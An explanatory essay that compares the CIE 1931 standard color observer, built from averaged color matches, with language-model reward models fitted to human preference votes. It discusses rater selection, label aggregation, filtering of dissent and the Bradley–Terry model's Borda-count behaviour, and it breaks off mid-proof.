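# Reward models as a standard observer, and the rater disagreement they average away

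## What a standard observer and a reward model are

A standard observer is a published set of averaged color-matching measurements that scientists and manufacturers use in place of a human eye. The International Commission on Illumination, or CIE after its French name, adopted the first one in 1931, and people still use it to specify the colors of paints, fabrics and screens. A reward model is a machine-learning model that AI developers train on human preferences and then use in place of a human judge. It gives a piece of text a single score, higher for text that people are more likely to prefer, and developers use the scores to train chatbots.

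A standard observer and a reward model each compress the responses of many people into one function. Researchers in colorimetry, the measurement of color, have had 95 years to find where their average fails, correct it and describe the variation around it. Reward models for language are much newer, so the people who build them may be able to learn from that history. No published work seems to make this comparison, so it remains an argument to be tested.

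### Matching colors

Light reaching the eye has a spectrum, which is the power it carries at each wavelength between roughly 400 and 700 nanometers (nm). Color vision keeps very little of this information. The retina has three classes of cone, the cells behind daytime vision, and each class absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others. Once a cone absorbs a photon, the photon's wavelength no longer affects the cone's response, so a dim light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can have the same effect as a bright light at one it absorbs poorly. Brainard and Stockman's handbook chapter *Colorimetry* describes cones as photon counters that are individually color-blind. People see color by comparing the counts from the three classes.

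Three adjustable lights can imitate any other light because there are only three counts to reproduce. Experimenters established that three were enough long before anyone had described the cells. In the experiment, an observer looks at a small disk split down the middle. One half shows a test light of a single wavelength, and the other a mixture of three fixed lights, called the primaries. In a well-known set of measurements from 1955, the primaries were a red of 645 nm, a green of 526 nm and a blue of 444 nm. The observer adjusts the three intensities until the halves look the same. The experimenter records the three amounts and repeats the match at another test wavelength.

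For nearly every test wavelength, no mixture on the other side quite works. Take a pure blue-green of 500 nm. The green and blue primaries together come close, but their mixture looks paler than the test light, because the green primary also excites the cones most sensitive to long wavelengths. Taking red out of the mixture would help, except that there is none left to take out. The observer instead adds red to the test half, which makes the test light paler too, until the halves agree. Smith and Pokorny (2003), in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination*, write such a match as an equation and rearrange it like ordinary algebra. With S for the test light, ≡ for "looks the same as" and a, b and c for the amounts:

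S + c·Red ≡ a·Green + b·Blue, and therefore S ≡ a·Green + b·Blue − c·Red

The minus sign indicates only which side of the disk the red light was on. Negative amounts arise because the sensitivities of the three cone classes overlap, so real primaries cannot excite one class at a time.

Plotted against wavelength, the three amounts form three curves, the color-matching functions r̄(λ), ḡ(λ) and b̄(λ). They give the red, green and blue that an observer needs to match one unit of light at wavelength λ. By themselves they cover only single-wavelength lights, which are rare outside laboratories. Their wider use rests on additivity, one of the laws of color mixture that Hermann Grassmann set out in 1853: if W matches X and Y matches Z, then W and Y together match X and Z together. Any light is a sum of single-wavelength parts, so the match for the whole is the sum of the matches for the parts.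 For a light with spectrum P(λ):

R = ∫ P(λ) r̄(λ) dλ,  G = ∫ P(λ) ḡ(λ) dλ,  B = ∫ P(λ) b̄(λ) dλ

R, G and B are the light's tristimulus values. In practice people use a table with steps of 1, 5 or 10 nm, so the integral becomes a weighted sum. A light with two units of power at 500 nm and one unit at 600 nm has a red value of 2·r̄(500) + r̄(600). The choice of primaries is a matter of convenience, since a 3 × 3 matrix converts the values for one set into the values for another. The CIE also publishes its functions for three imaginary primaries, X, Y and Z, for which no amount is negative.

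### Lights that match, and for whom

Many different spectra share the same three tristimulus values. Two lights with different spectra that look the same to an observer are called metamers, and the phenomenon is called metamerism. Color reproduction depends on metamerism because a screen showing a lemon emits a mixture of its primaries that matches the lemon's tristimulus values but not its spectrum.

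Strictly, all of this holds for one person. In *Statistical properties of color matching functions* (2020), da Fonseca and Samengo define the functions as an average over one person's repeated settings, and note that the CIE averaged over people instead. The standard observer is a hypothetical person whose color-matching functions are the means of a group. With the table and an instrument that measures spectra, anyone can calculate whether two lights match without asking a person to look. According to the CIE's *Colorimetry* (2006), a since-superseded edition of the standard, using a fixed set of functions makes tristimulus values from different times and places comparable.

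The standard observer is an average of only a few dozen people, according to Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026) in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*. Individuals differ from it in the pigment of the lens, in the yellow pigment over the central retina, and in the density and peak sensitivity of the cone pigments. Two lights with equal tristimulus values for the standard observer can therefore look different to a particular person, an effect called observer metamerism. It is worst for lights made of a few narrow bands, because a narrow band samples a person's color-matching functions at practically a single point, while a broad band averages that person's differences from the standard over many wavelengths. In *Evaluating color consistency between the LCD display and varied wide color gamuts* (2026), for example, thirty observers disagreed far more over whites from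 a laser projector than over whites from ordinary LCD screens.

To measure the size of a mismatch, color scientists use a formula called CIEDE2000, whose unit is ΔE00. The calculation converts each color's tristimulus values into lightness, chroma (roughly, strength of color) and hue, and combines the differences ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′. Under reference viewing conditions:

ΔE00 = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

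The S terms adjust for the region of color space, because people notice small steps more easily in some regions than in others, and R_T is a correction for blues. A ΔE00 of about 1 is near the smallest difference people notice, though the threshold varies with the task. Dental researchers care about this threshold because a filling has to match its tooth. *Evaluation of color stability on resin composite specimens using different polishing kits* puts the difference that half of observers can see at 0.8 to 1.30, but the twenty dentists and twenty patients in *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs* had thresholds near 2.3. Korchagin and colleagues point out that the calibration of ΔE00 holds for the standard observer and that no color-difference formula for individual observers exists, so researchers measure people's departures from the average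 in a unit calibrated to that average.

### Voting on answers

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting judgments from people, who find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Sometimes there is no correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, for example, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better.

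The basic unit of data is a prompt, two responses to it and a rater's choice between them. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, the rater held a conversation with a model, saw two candidate replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for ties. For training, the developers kept only the direction of the preference and discarded its strength. The preference is relative, so the rater may have picked the less bad of two wrong responses. A reward model's rater pool is the people whose judgments train or test it, and a response's vote share is the fraction of them who prefer it to the other response in the pair. AI models now supply some of the votes too, in proportions that are not public for the latest systems.

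The usual bridge from votes to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response to a prompt x has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

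In a reward model, r is the output of a neural network that reads the prompt and the response and returns one number. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The walkinglabs tutorial *Reward Models* gives the same formula, averaged over all pairs in the data. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the training step pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's much harder.

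Developers use the fitted scores in two main ways, neither of which needs a rater to read the new responses. They can have a chatbot generate, say, sixteen responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. They can also train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores each response the chatbot generates and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely.

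### One function in place of many people

In both fields, someone fits a single function to many people's responses to stimuli, and others then consult the function instead of the people. A paint manufacturer calculates tristimulus values instead of assembling a panel of observers, and a developer computes a score instead of collecting votes. The function is useful mostly because it is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but that result doesn't show what the people disagreed about. Lambert sees a tension in doing this with preferences, because reinforcement learning was developed for clearly defined goals and fits poorly when many individual desires are combined into one function.

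The likeness has limits. An observer at the split disk reports three quantities, and the color calculation reduces each light to three numbers. A rater's vote gives one bit, and the reward model reduces each response to one number. A larger difference is that color matches are additive, so a table of matches for single wavelengths determines the match for every possible light. Brainard and Stockman report that Grassmann's laws, which include additivity, have held up well under extensive testing. No such law connects the votes on one pair of answers with the votes on the next, so a reward model's scores for new text depend on how well the network generalizes from the responses raters compared.

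Color matches are also more stable than preferences. Two lights that match in one setting still match, to a good approximation, when the surroundings change. Lambert notes that preferences change over a person's experience, may shift while the person labels many examples in a row, and depend on how a screen displays the options.

### A wrong mean and a missing spread

Critics of an average may have either of two faults in mind, and the repairs are different.

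The function may not give the mean response of the people it represents. The 1931 standard observer has this fault. Brainard and Stockman cite considerable evidence that its color-matching functions differ from those of the average human observer, and Ragoo, Farup and Wold (2024), in *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions*, say the errors occur especially at the blue and violet end of the spectrum. Better measurements can correct the mean, but the result is still a single function.

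The function may also be right about the mean but carry no information about the spread, meaning how far people lie from the average and in which directions. A more accurate average does not solve this problem. Korchagin and colleagues showed this in simulation. They built five test colors from many different sets of narrow-band primaries, all matching exactly for the standard observer, and computed what 151 modeled individuals would see. When the primaries were chosen for fine control of the color, the individuals' colors lay on average 1.9 to 4.9 ΔE00 from the intended one, depending on the test color. Choosing primaries to limit disagreement lowered that range to 0.6 to 1.9. The standard observer's tristimulus values were the same in both cases, so nobody could have detected the difference from them.

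The same distinction applies to votes. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one. A reward model is right about the mean if it scores the short answer 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.70, and wrong about it if it scores the long answer higher. But the gap would be 0.85 whether the other 30 raters are a stable group with different tastes or people who might well vote the other way tomorrow.

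Whether an average gets the mean wrong or only hides the spread can depend on whom it is meant to represent. The lens of the eye yellows with age, and Ragoo and colleagues cite an estimate that its optical density grows by 38% between the ages of 20 and 60. Color-matching functions averaged over twenty-year-olds may therefore be right about the mean for that age but wrong about the mean for sixty-year-olds. In a population of all ages, much of the same difference counts as spread. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular chatbots. A reward model that fits these workers' average vote exactly could still miss the average of the people who use the chatbot.

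## Building an average observer from color matches

In the early twentieth century, manufacturers wanted to specify colors in numbers, and laboratories responded with methods that *The Fundamentals of Color Measurement* describes as unrelated and often inconsistent. In 1922 the Optical Society of America recommended a common set of data, which laboratories around the world soon adopted. The 1931 standard observer replaced those data. Judd (1933) printed the new tables for American users, along with forms for the calculations, in *The 1931 I.C.I. Standard Observer And Coordinate System For Colorimetry* ("I.C.I." is another abbreviation for the CIE).

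The makers of the 1931 observer chose whom to measure, what to hold constant and how to combine the results. Several of these choices removed differences between people before anyone averaged the results.

### The brightness curve of 1924

The average observer was built partly from a curve of the eye's sensitivity that was older than the color matches. The curve, written V(λ), gives the brightness of one watt of light at wavelength λ as a fraction of the brightness of one watt at 555 nm, where the eye is most sensitive. Gas, oil and electric lamps give light of different colors, and laboratories had no common standard lamp until 1948. Hardis's essay *Visibility of Radiant Energy* explains that only human observers could reliably compare two lamps, and they disagreed when the colors differed much. An agreed curve would let a laboratory calculate the comparison instead.

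Gibson and Tyndall (1923) tested 52 people for *Visibility of Radiant Energy*, at the request of the CIE's American committee and with money from General Electric. Each observer looked at a divided disk whose halves showed two wavelengths a few nanometers apart, and judged when they were equally bright. The halves had nearly the same hue, which made the judgment easier. They collected the resulting brightness ratios at about two dozen wavelengths and drew a smooth curve through them. They then multiplied together about a hundred ratios read from the curve to link one end of the spectrum to the other.

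Each person's luminosity curve is built from a chain of ratios, so its overall height is arbitrary, and two people's curves cannot be compared until they are scaled. Gibson and Tyndall scaled every curve to enclose the same area, which amounts to assuming that a standard lamp looks equally bright to everyone. They also divided the observers into two halves by how well they repeated their results on another day, and gave the better half double weight. They kept Observer 23, who confused reds with greens, and noted that some people with normal color vision had more unusual curves than his.

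They based their recommended curve on an existing one from the Illuminating Engineering Society, not on the mean of their 52 observers. They replaced its values between 510 and 550 nm with those from an earlier study of 125 people, and raised it a little between about 620 and 690 nm. These changes kept the curve consistent with a separate measurement on lamplight. In the violet they kept the society's figures because they had no good reason to change them, and warned readers to treat them as "tentative only". The CIE adopted the curve in 1924, and Stockman considers the choice a mistake that still causes problems in colorimetry.

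### The seventeen observers

W. David Wright and John Guild collected the color matches independently in and near London in the late 1920s. Wright measured ten people at Imperial College, and Guild measured seven at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* retraces their work from the raw matches to the final tables. Guild did his experiments more than a year before Wright began, but Wright published first.

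Wright's observers looked at a square about 2° wide, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. A horizontal line divided it into two rectangles, one showing a single wavelength and the other a mixture of three primaries at 650, 530 and 460 nm. Guild used the same principle but made his primaries by placing red, green and blue filters in front of white lamps. He measured at 36 wavelengths and later drew curves to fill in the rest of the spectrum at 5 nm steps.

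The experiments deliberately used a small field to simplify the matches. An image 2° wide falls on the fovea, the central part of the retina, which has cones but no rods, the cells we use to see in dim light. A match therefore depends only on the three cone classes. The resulting functions strictly apply only to small patches of color, and the CIE added a separate observer for larger fields in 1964.

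Broadbent says Wright's ten observers had normal color vision but does not say how Wright or Guild found their volunteers. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *CIE colorimetric system* adds that the participants in both experiments were young. About one man in twelve of European descent has an inherited difficulty with reds and greens, so excluding people with color deficiencies leaves out a sizable minority.

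Color matching gives a technical reason for the exclusion. Someone who lacks one of the three cone classes can match any light with two primaries. Given three, they can match it in infinitely many ways, so there is no single set of amounts to average. People who have all three classes, but one with an unusual sensitivity, do settle on a single set of amounts, but most observers would reject their matches. A brightness judgment involves adjusting only one quantity, which is why Gibson and Tyndall could get a usable curve from observer 23.

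Wright later studied the color-blind people he had left out, and according to the Colour Group's *W.D. Wright Obituary*, this research led to the first definitive descriptions of the main types of color blindness. A test in the magazine *Picture Post* helped him find about twenty people with a very rare type, who confuse bluish and yellowish colors. The 1931 observer remained an average of people with normal color vision, so there is no reason to expect it to predict what color-blind people see.

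### What the choice of units removed

An observer's three dial readings depend on the brightness of the test light. Wright therefore divided each reading by the sum of the three to get proportions that add up to 1, called chromaticity coordinates. These still depend on how much light counts as one unit of red, green or blue. Wright chose the units so that equal amounts of red and green matched a yellow of 582 nm, and equal amounts of green and blue matched a blue-green of 494 nm. In both matches, a little of the remaining primary was added to the test light.

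Wright's choice of units eliminated one large source of variation between people. The yellow pigment over the central retina, which is denser in some people than in others, acts as a filter in front of the cones. Suppose that two observers have identical cones, and that the second has extra pigment that passes a fraction t(λ) of the light at each wavelength. If the first observer needs amounts R, G and B to match a test light at λ, the second needs:

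R · t(λ)/t(650),  G · t(λ)/t(530),  B · t(λ)/t(460)

The factor t(λ) multiplies all three amounts and cancels when Wright divides by their sum. The other factors are the same for every test light, so they only change the size of the units. For example, if the pigment blocks half the light at 460 nm and none at 530 or 650 nm, every match the second observer makes contains twice as much blue relative to red and green. Wright's method makes that observer's unit of blue twice as large, so the two observers' coordinates are identical.

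The differences in pigment reappeared when the observers matched white. White light contains all wavelengths, and the pigment absorbs more of some than of others, so no change of units can cancel its effect. Broadbent reports that the ten observers' coordinates varied only slightly for single wavelengths but widely for the NPL's standard white, where the red coordinate ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the green from 0.32 to 0.54.

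Wright needed a single white match for the next step, and an empirical graphical method gave him 0.243 red, 0.410 green and 0.347 blue. Broadbent considers the precision of these values questionable, given how much the observers differed. Wright then changed the units again so that equal amounts of the three primaries matched this white. He multiplied every red coordinate by 0.333/0.243, or 1.37, applied the corresponding factors to green and blue, and divided by the new sum. The red factor would have been 2.22 with the lowest individual red value and 0.95 with the highest. The standard observer thus has roughly the pigmentation of a typical member of Wright's and Guild's groups, and its functions do not include the spread in white matches.

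### One wavelength worked through

To compare his results with Guild's, Wright had to express them in the same primaries. The NPL used lights of 700, 546.1 and 435.8 nm. These are themselves wavelengths of the spectrum, so Wright's curves already contained the amounts of his own primaries that matched them. Solving those three equations in reverse gives each of his primaries in terms of the NPL's. In Broadbent's reconstruction, one unit of Wright's green comes out as:

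Green(530) ≡ −0.3272 Red(700) + 0.9475 Green(546.1) + 0.0318 Blue(435.8)

Strictly speaking, each observer has their own conversion equations, because the equations consist of that person's matches, but Wright used a single set to convert the group's averages.

A test light of 530 nm is the simplest to follow through the rest of the calculation because it is identical to Wright's green primary. All ten observers therefore match it with one unit of green only. Dividing the three amounts in the equation by their sum, 0.652, gives the coordinates in the NPL primaries. Guild then averaged Wright's coordinates with his own, but this example uses only Wright's.

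Before the CIE's 1931 meeting, the participants changed the white again. They decided that equal amounts of the primaries should match a theoretical white with the same power at every wavelength, instead of the NPL's lamp. In the old units, this white had coordinates of 0.3013, 0.3140 and 0.3847. Converting a color's coordinates to the new units means multiplying them by 1.106, 1.062 and 0.866 (one third divided by each of the white's coordinates), then again dividing the results by their sum.

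The coordinates are still only proportions. They give the mixture that looks like 530 nm light, but not how much of it one watt of that light requires. Neither experiment supplied that number directly, so the CIE's calculation took it from V(λ). It assumes that the brightness of a mixture is the sum of the brightnesses of its parts. One unit of the red, green and blue primaries has a relative brightness of 1, 4.5907 and 0.0601. One unit of the mixture for 530 nm therefore has a brightness of:

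(−0.539 × 1) + (1.498 × 4.5907) + (0.041 × 0.0601) = 6.34

V(530) is 0.862, so the match must contain 0.862/6.34 = 0.136 units. Multiplying the coordinates by 0.136 gives the color-matching functions at 530 nm.

| Step | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts of Wright's primaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amounts of the NPL primaries | −0.327 | 0.948 | 0.032 |
| Divided by their sum | −0.502 | 1.453 | 0.049 |
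| After the change of white | −0.539 | 1.498 | 0.041 |
| Multiplied by 0.136 | −0.0733 | 0.2037 | 0.0056 |
| CIE's 1931 table | −0.0710 | 0.2032 | 0.0055 |

The result is within about 3% of the CIE's figure for each primary. Most of the gap may come from leaving out Guild's half of the average and a later round of smoothing.

Because of the last multiplication, any error in the brightness curve V(λ) carries over into the color standard. If V(λ) is 10% too low at some wavelength, all three color-matching functions are 10% too low there, even if every observer made perfect color matches. The standard observer combines color matches from seventeen people with a brightness curve for which Hardis reports that Gibson and Tyndall drew on data from more than 200. Adding more color-matching observers would not reduce an error in that curve.

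### From RGB to XYZ

Converting the functions to the imaginary primaries X, Y and Z needed no new measurements. Broadbent leaves this step to a 1997 account by Fairman, Brill and Hemmendinger. The conversion is a fixed set of three equations:

X = 2.7689 R + 1.7517 G + 1.1302 B
Y = 1.0000 R + 4.5907 G + 0.0601 B
Z = 0.0565 G + 5.5943 B

The multipliers in the equation for Y are the relative brightnesses of the three primaries. The function for Y, ȳ(λ), is therefore identical to V(λ), and the Y value of any light measures its brightness. The multipliers in each equation add up to 5.65, so a white with equal power at every wavelength has equal X, Y and Z.

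At 500 nm, the CIE's RGB functions have a red value of −0.072. The Ocean Optics Book's *Color Matching* works through the XYZ values for the same wavelength, which are all positive (0.0049, 0.3230 and 0.2720). No observer set these amounts in an experiment, because no real lights correspond to X, Y and Z.

### How well the two data sets agreed

Guild did not see Wright's results expressed in the NPL primaries until Wright published them, and he found them almost identical to his own. In Broadbent's plot of the two sets, Wright's points lie close to Guild's curves across the whole spectrum. Their estimates of the relative brightness of the primaries were also close. Wright's were 1, 4.33 and 0.047, though he admitted that his brightness measurements were not very reliable, and Guild's were about 1, 4.41 and 0.052.

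The agreement between Wright's and Guild's averages is good evidence that neither instrument had distorted them, because Wright's spectral primaries and Guild's filters were unlikely to produce the same error by chance. It is much weaker evidence that people see alike, because it compares only group means, and Wright had chosen units that canceled differences in pigment. The agreement also could not reveal a fault in V(λ), which entered the calculation afterwards.

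The scientists knew that individuals differed. Gibson and Tyndall thought their comparisons with earlier studies cast doubt on any conclusion drawn from very few observers. One of their own observers had been unusually sensitive to red early in the work and was extremely sensitive to blue a few months later. In 1935, four years after the CIE adopted a standard based partly on Wright's averages, Wright and Pitt published results for their own eyes. They stressed that vision research needs complete data for individual observers rather than group averages. A manufacturer who wants two factories to agree on a color has less use for individual data, and a single table works well for that purpose.

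### What nobody published

No one can repeat the calculation exactly because the published record is incomplete. Wright printed his original coordinates only as a graph and did not give the values at the three NPL wavelengths that the conversion requires. Broadbent had to estimate them by fitting curves and working backwards from later tables. With these estimates, he reproduced all but 4 of Wright's 93 converted values to within 0.002.

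*Referee's report by Frank Twyman* (1931) recommended publishing Guild's paper in full, and the paper appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society. It includes the table of averaged coordinates, but Guild never adequately described how he smoothed and averaged them. Broadbent found that the published averages differ slightly from those he calculated from the two data sets.

The largest gap in the published account comes just before the end of the calculation. In 1932 Guild and his colleague T. Smith explained that they had altered the averages because of a numerical error in one of Wright's figures and other irregularities. They did not identify the error, which Broadbent places at or near 500 nm, and they never published the altered table. Without the alterations, the calculation gives values that differ from the CIE's by small but significant amounts. Broadbent suspects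 that they were hurrying to finish before the 1931 meeting.

Broadbent obtained the missing table by starting from the CIE's published functions and reversing the last steps of the calculation. When he then ran those steps forward, his final figures were bound to match the CIE's almost perfectly. The match shows that the steps are consistent with each other, but not whether Smith and Guild's corrections were right.

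### An average of measured amounts

Despite these gaps, Wright and Guild were clearly averaging a physical quantity. Each coordinate began as an amount of light that an observer had set on an instrument. If one person's green coordinate at some wavelength is 1.40 and another's is 1.50, the mean is 1.45, and anyone with the apparatus can set up that mixture and look at it. A researcher can also compare the difference of 0.10 with the differences at other wavelengths or between other people.

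The scale is partly a convention. Wright could have tied his units to wavelengths other than 582 and 494 nm, and the averages would have come out slightly different. Gibson and Tyndall tested a similar choice by scaling their brightness curves to equal height instead of equal area. The average of all 52 people hardly changed, while the average of a subgroup of 14 shifted a little. Any such convention applies to every observer in the same way, and the underlying readings are amounts of physical light. If the observers had only reported which of two mixtures looked closer to the test light, as raters do with pairs of answers, Wright and Guild would have needed a model to infer amounts they could average.

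## Building a reward model from rater votes

Before fitting a reward model to votes, developers make many of the choices that Wright and Guild made. They decide whom to ask, what to tell them, how many people should judge each pair and what to do when raters disagree.

### Who votes, and on what instructions

Developers buy many of their votes from data vendors. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks and the developer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public datasets come from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

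In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe building the latest of these with more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. The vendor Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and another vendor, Translated, supplied raters for questions in languages other than English. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. All raters could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model.

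The pool of raters is far larger than the seventeen people behind the 1931 observer, but each rater covers a much smaller share of what is being measured. The published set has 40,476 pairs with three retained judgments each, or roughly 19 judgments per rater. Wright could have drawn a complete set of curves for any one of his observers because each matched the whole spectrum, but 19 votes are too few to draw a complete preference function for one rater.

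Screening for expertise makes sense when an answer can be wrong, because a programmer is more likely to notice that code fails. It is harder to justify for matters of taste, where it only makes the raters less like the people who will use the chatbot. NVIDIA's first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), had a narrower pool of about 200 raters, all in the United States, who took a training course and a test on 35 sample responses.

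Raters also receive instructions on what to value. Wang and colleagues told those who judged code to check whether it had enough comments and followed established styles. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier release, used a language model to classify raters' written reasons. About 90% of the explanations mentioned qualities close to those the dataset measures, such as helpfulness and correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user. People may not know or admit why they prefer something, so these figures describe their explanations better than their motives. Still, a reward model trained on such votes probably averages how people apply a set of guidelines as much as it averages their tastes. Wright's observers only had to make two halves of a field look the same.

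Other votes come from the public. On the website Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks one, so only the person who asked the question judges each pair. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 of these votes. They also had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the same pairs.

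AI judges have made much larger datasets possible. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. Its developers assembled the set by having AI judges extend the work of human judges. A large dataset like this can have a very small rater pool. One of Driss and colleagues' mixtures has about 45,000 votes from people and 110,000 from Gemini, so a single model accounts for more than twice as many votes as all the people combined.

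Driss and colleagues weighted each training example by how much it helped a reward model predict a small set of trusted judgments. When the trusted set covered science, mathematics and programming, weighting the human votes this way lowered the loss on new judgments of the same kind by 15%. With suitable weights, mixtures of human and AI labels also gave better results than either source alone. The procedure can reduce the influence of spam and careless votes, but whoever supplies the trusted judgments determines how much everyone else's vote counts.

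### From split votes to one label

Raters often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair, after excluding pairs where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Developers can train on a split vote in several ways, and the reward model learns something different from each.

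Suppose that three of five raters prefer A and two prefer B. If the developer keeps all five votes, the average loss for a score difference d in A's favor is:

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

This loss is smallest when σ(d) equals the vote share of 0.6, at d = 0.41. A soft label, which uses the vote share as the training target, leads to the same difference. A majority label records only that A won, so the loss becomes −log σ(d). That loss keeps falling as d grows, so this pair puts no limit on how far training widens the gap.

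| Treatment of a 3–2 vote | Target for A | Best score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all five votes | 60% | 0.41 |
| Soft label | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority label | 100% | As large as possible |
| Discard the pair | None | Depends on other pairs |

Many prominent developers deliberately take a majority vote and treat the minority's votes as noise, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels, which record the spread of people's answers, because it considers that spread a better target than any one answer when people disagree systematically. The advantage of soft labels may depend on having enough votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared methods on images that several people had labeled. With only a few labels per image, training on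 individual votes worked better than training on their proportions, but with the full set of labels the two did equally well.

At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to grade each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three grades closest to one another and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than 2. Otherwise, they averaged the three grades and rounded to a whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the published dataset but did not train reward models on them.

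The filter can reverse a result. Suppose three raters find the first response slightly better and two find the second much better, giving grades of −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3. The mean of all five is 0.6, which favors the second response. The filter keeps the three closest grades, all −1, and drops the two 3s, so the published label favors the first.

The agreement statistics also exclude the people who disagreed. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and attribute part of it to the filtering. For the previous dataset in the series, they report 0.878 on 9,125 filtered pairs, while *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 on about 12,000 pairs with three to five judgments each. Removing the people who disagreed probably explains much of the difference.

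In 1923, Gibson and Tyndall gave double weight to the observers who best repeated their own results. NVIDIA's filter keeps grades that agree with other people's. *HelpSteer2* (2024) also removed annotations from raters who consistently disagreed with the rest, though it acknowledged that some differences came from individual preference. Someone with unusual but perfectly steady judgments would have received double weight from Gibson and Tyndall but would lose most of their votes under NVIDIA's rules.

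### What the score is an average of

Even a developer who keeps every vote does not obtain the average strength of people's preferences. Suppose that 60% of raters favor response A by 2 units and 40% favor response B by 5 units, and that each person votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A member of the majority picks A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and a member of the minority does so with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%. The vote share for A is:

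0.6·σ(2) + 0.4·σ(−5) = 0.531

A single reward model reproduces this share by scoring A higher by log(0.531/0.469), which is about 0.125. The mean of the individual preferences is:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

The reward model therefore scores A slightly higher than B, although the raters' mean utility is higher for B by a larger margin. More data would not help, because 0.531 is already the exact vote share.

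The discrepancy arises because the logistic function flattens out. Someone who favors B by 5 units already votes for it more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference barely changes how they vote. If the minority favored B by 50 units instead of 5, mean utility would be 18.8 higher for B, but the reward model would still score A higher, by 0.114.

A linear link between utility and vote probability would avoid this problem. Suppose a person who favors A by d units votes for it with probability 1/2 + d/20. The majority would then choose A 60% of the time and the minority 25% of the time, giving A 46% of all votes. Converting that share back with the same formula gives exactly −0.8, the mean preference. Halpern and colleagues explain that votes reliably identify the response with the higher mean utility only if the link is linear. With the logistic link, two groups can produce the same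 votes but have means with opposite signs. A population in which everyone favors A by 0.125 would also give it 53.1% of the votes.

Measured quantities can be averaged directly, whatever the shape of their distribution. If 60% of Wright's observers had needed 2 units more green than some reference amount and 40% had needed 5 units less, the mean would have been 0.8 units below the reference. Preferences could be averaged the same way if people could report them as amounts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a model fitted to utilities by least squares would converge on their mean.

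Preferences have no natural unit, however, which weakens the case for treating −0.8 as the right answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 5 units means only that a person picks B 99.3% of the time. A decisive person might do that over a trivial difference in wording. If the minority's 5 units equaled 2.5 of the majority's, the mean would favor A by 0.2. Wright could put his observers on a common scale by having each match the same two lights, but nobody has an equivalent for utilities. Graded answers do not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's raters mostly gave grades near −2 and 2, while Translated's raters gave grades closer to the middle, and they suspect the vendors' training may be one reason.

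Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend the mean of individual utilities as the natural target. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change how that person votes, so it should not change the group's ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of individual utilities meets this requirement, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally. The proof assumes that the unit for measuring each person's utility is already set.

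### The Borda result

With only two responses, the reward model ranks the one with more votes higher. With three or more, it has to combine several vote shares into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response wins against the other responses.

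Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, no small change in any single score can improve the fit. For this to hold, the predicted and actual win rates of each response y must agree on average over its opponents z:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z)

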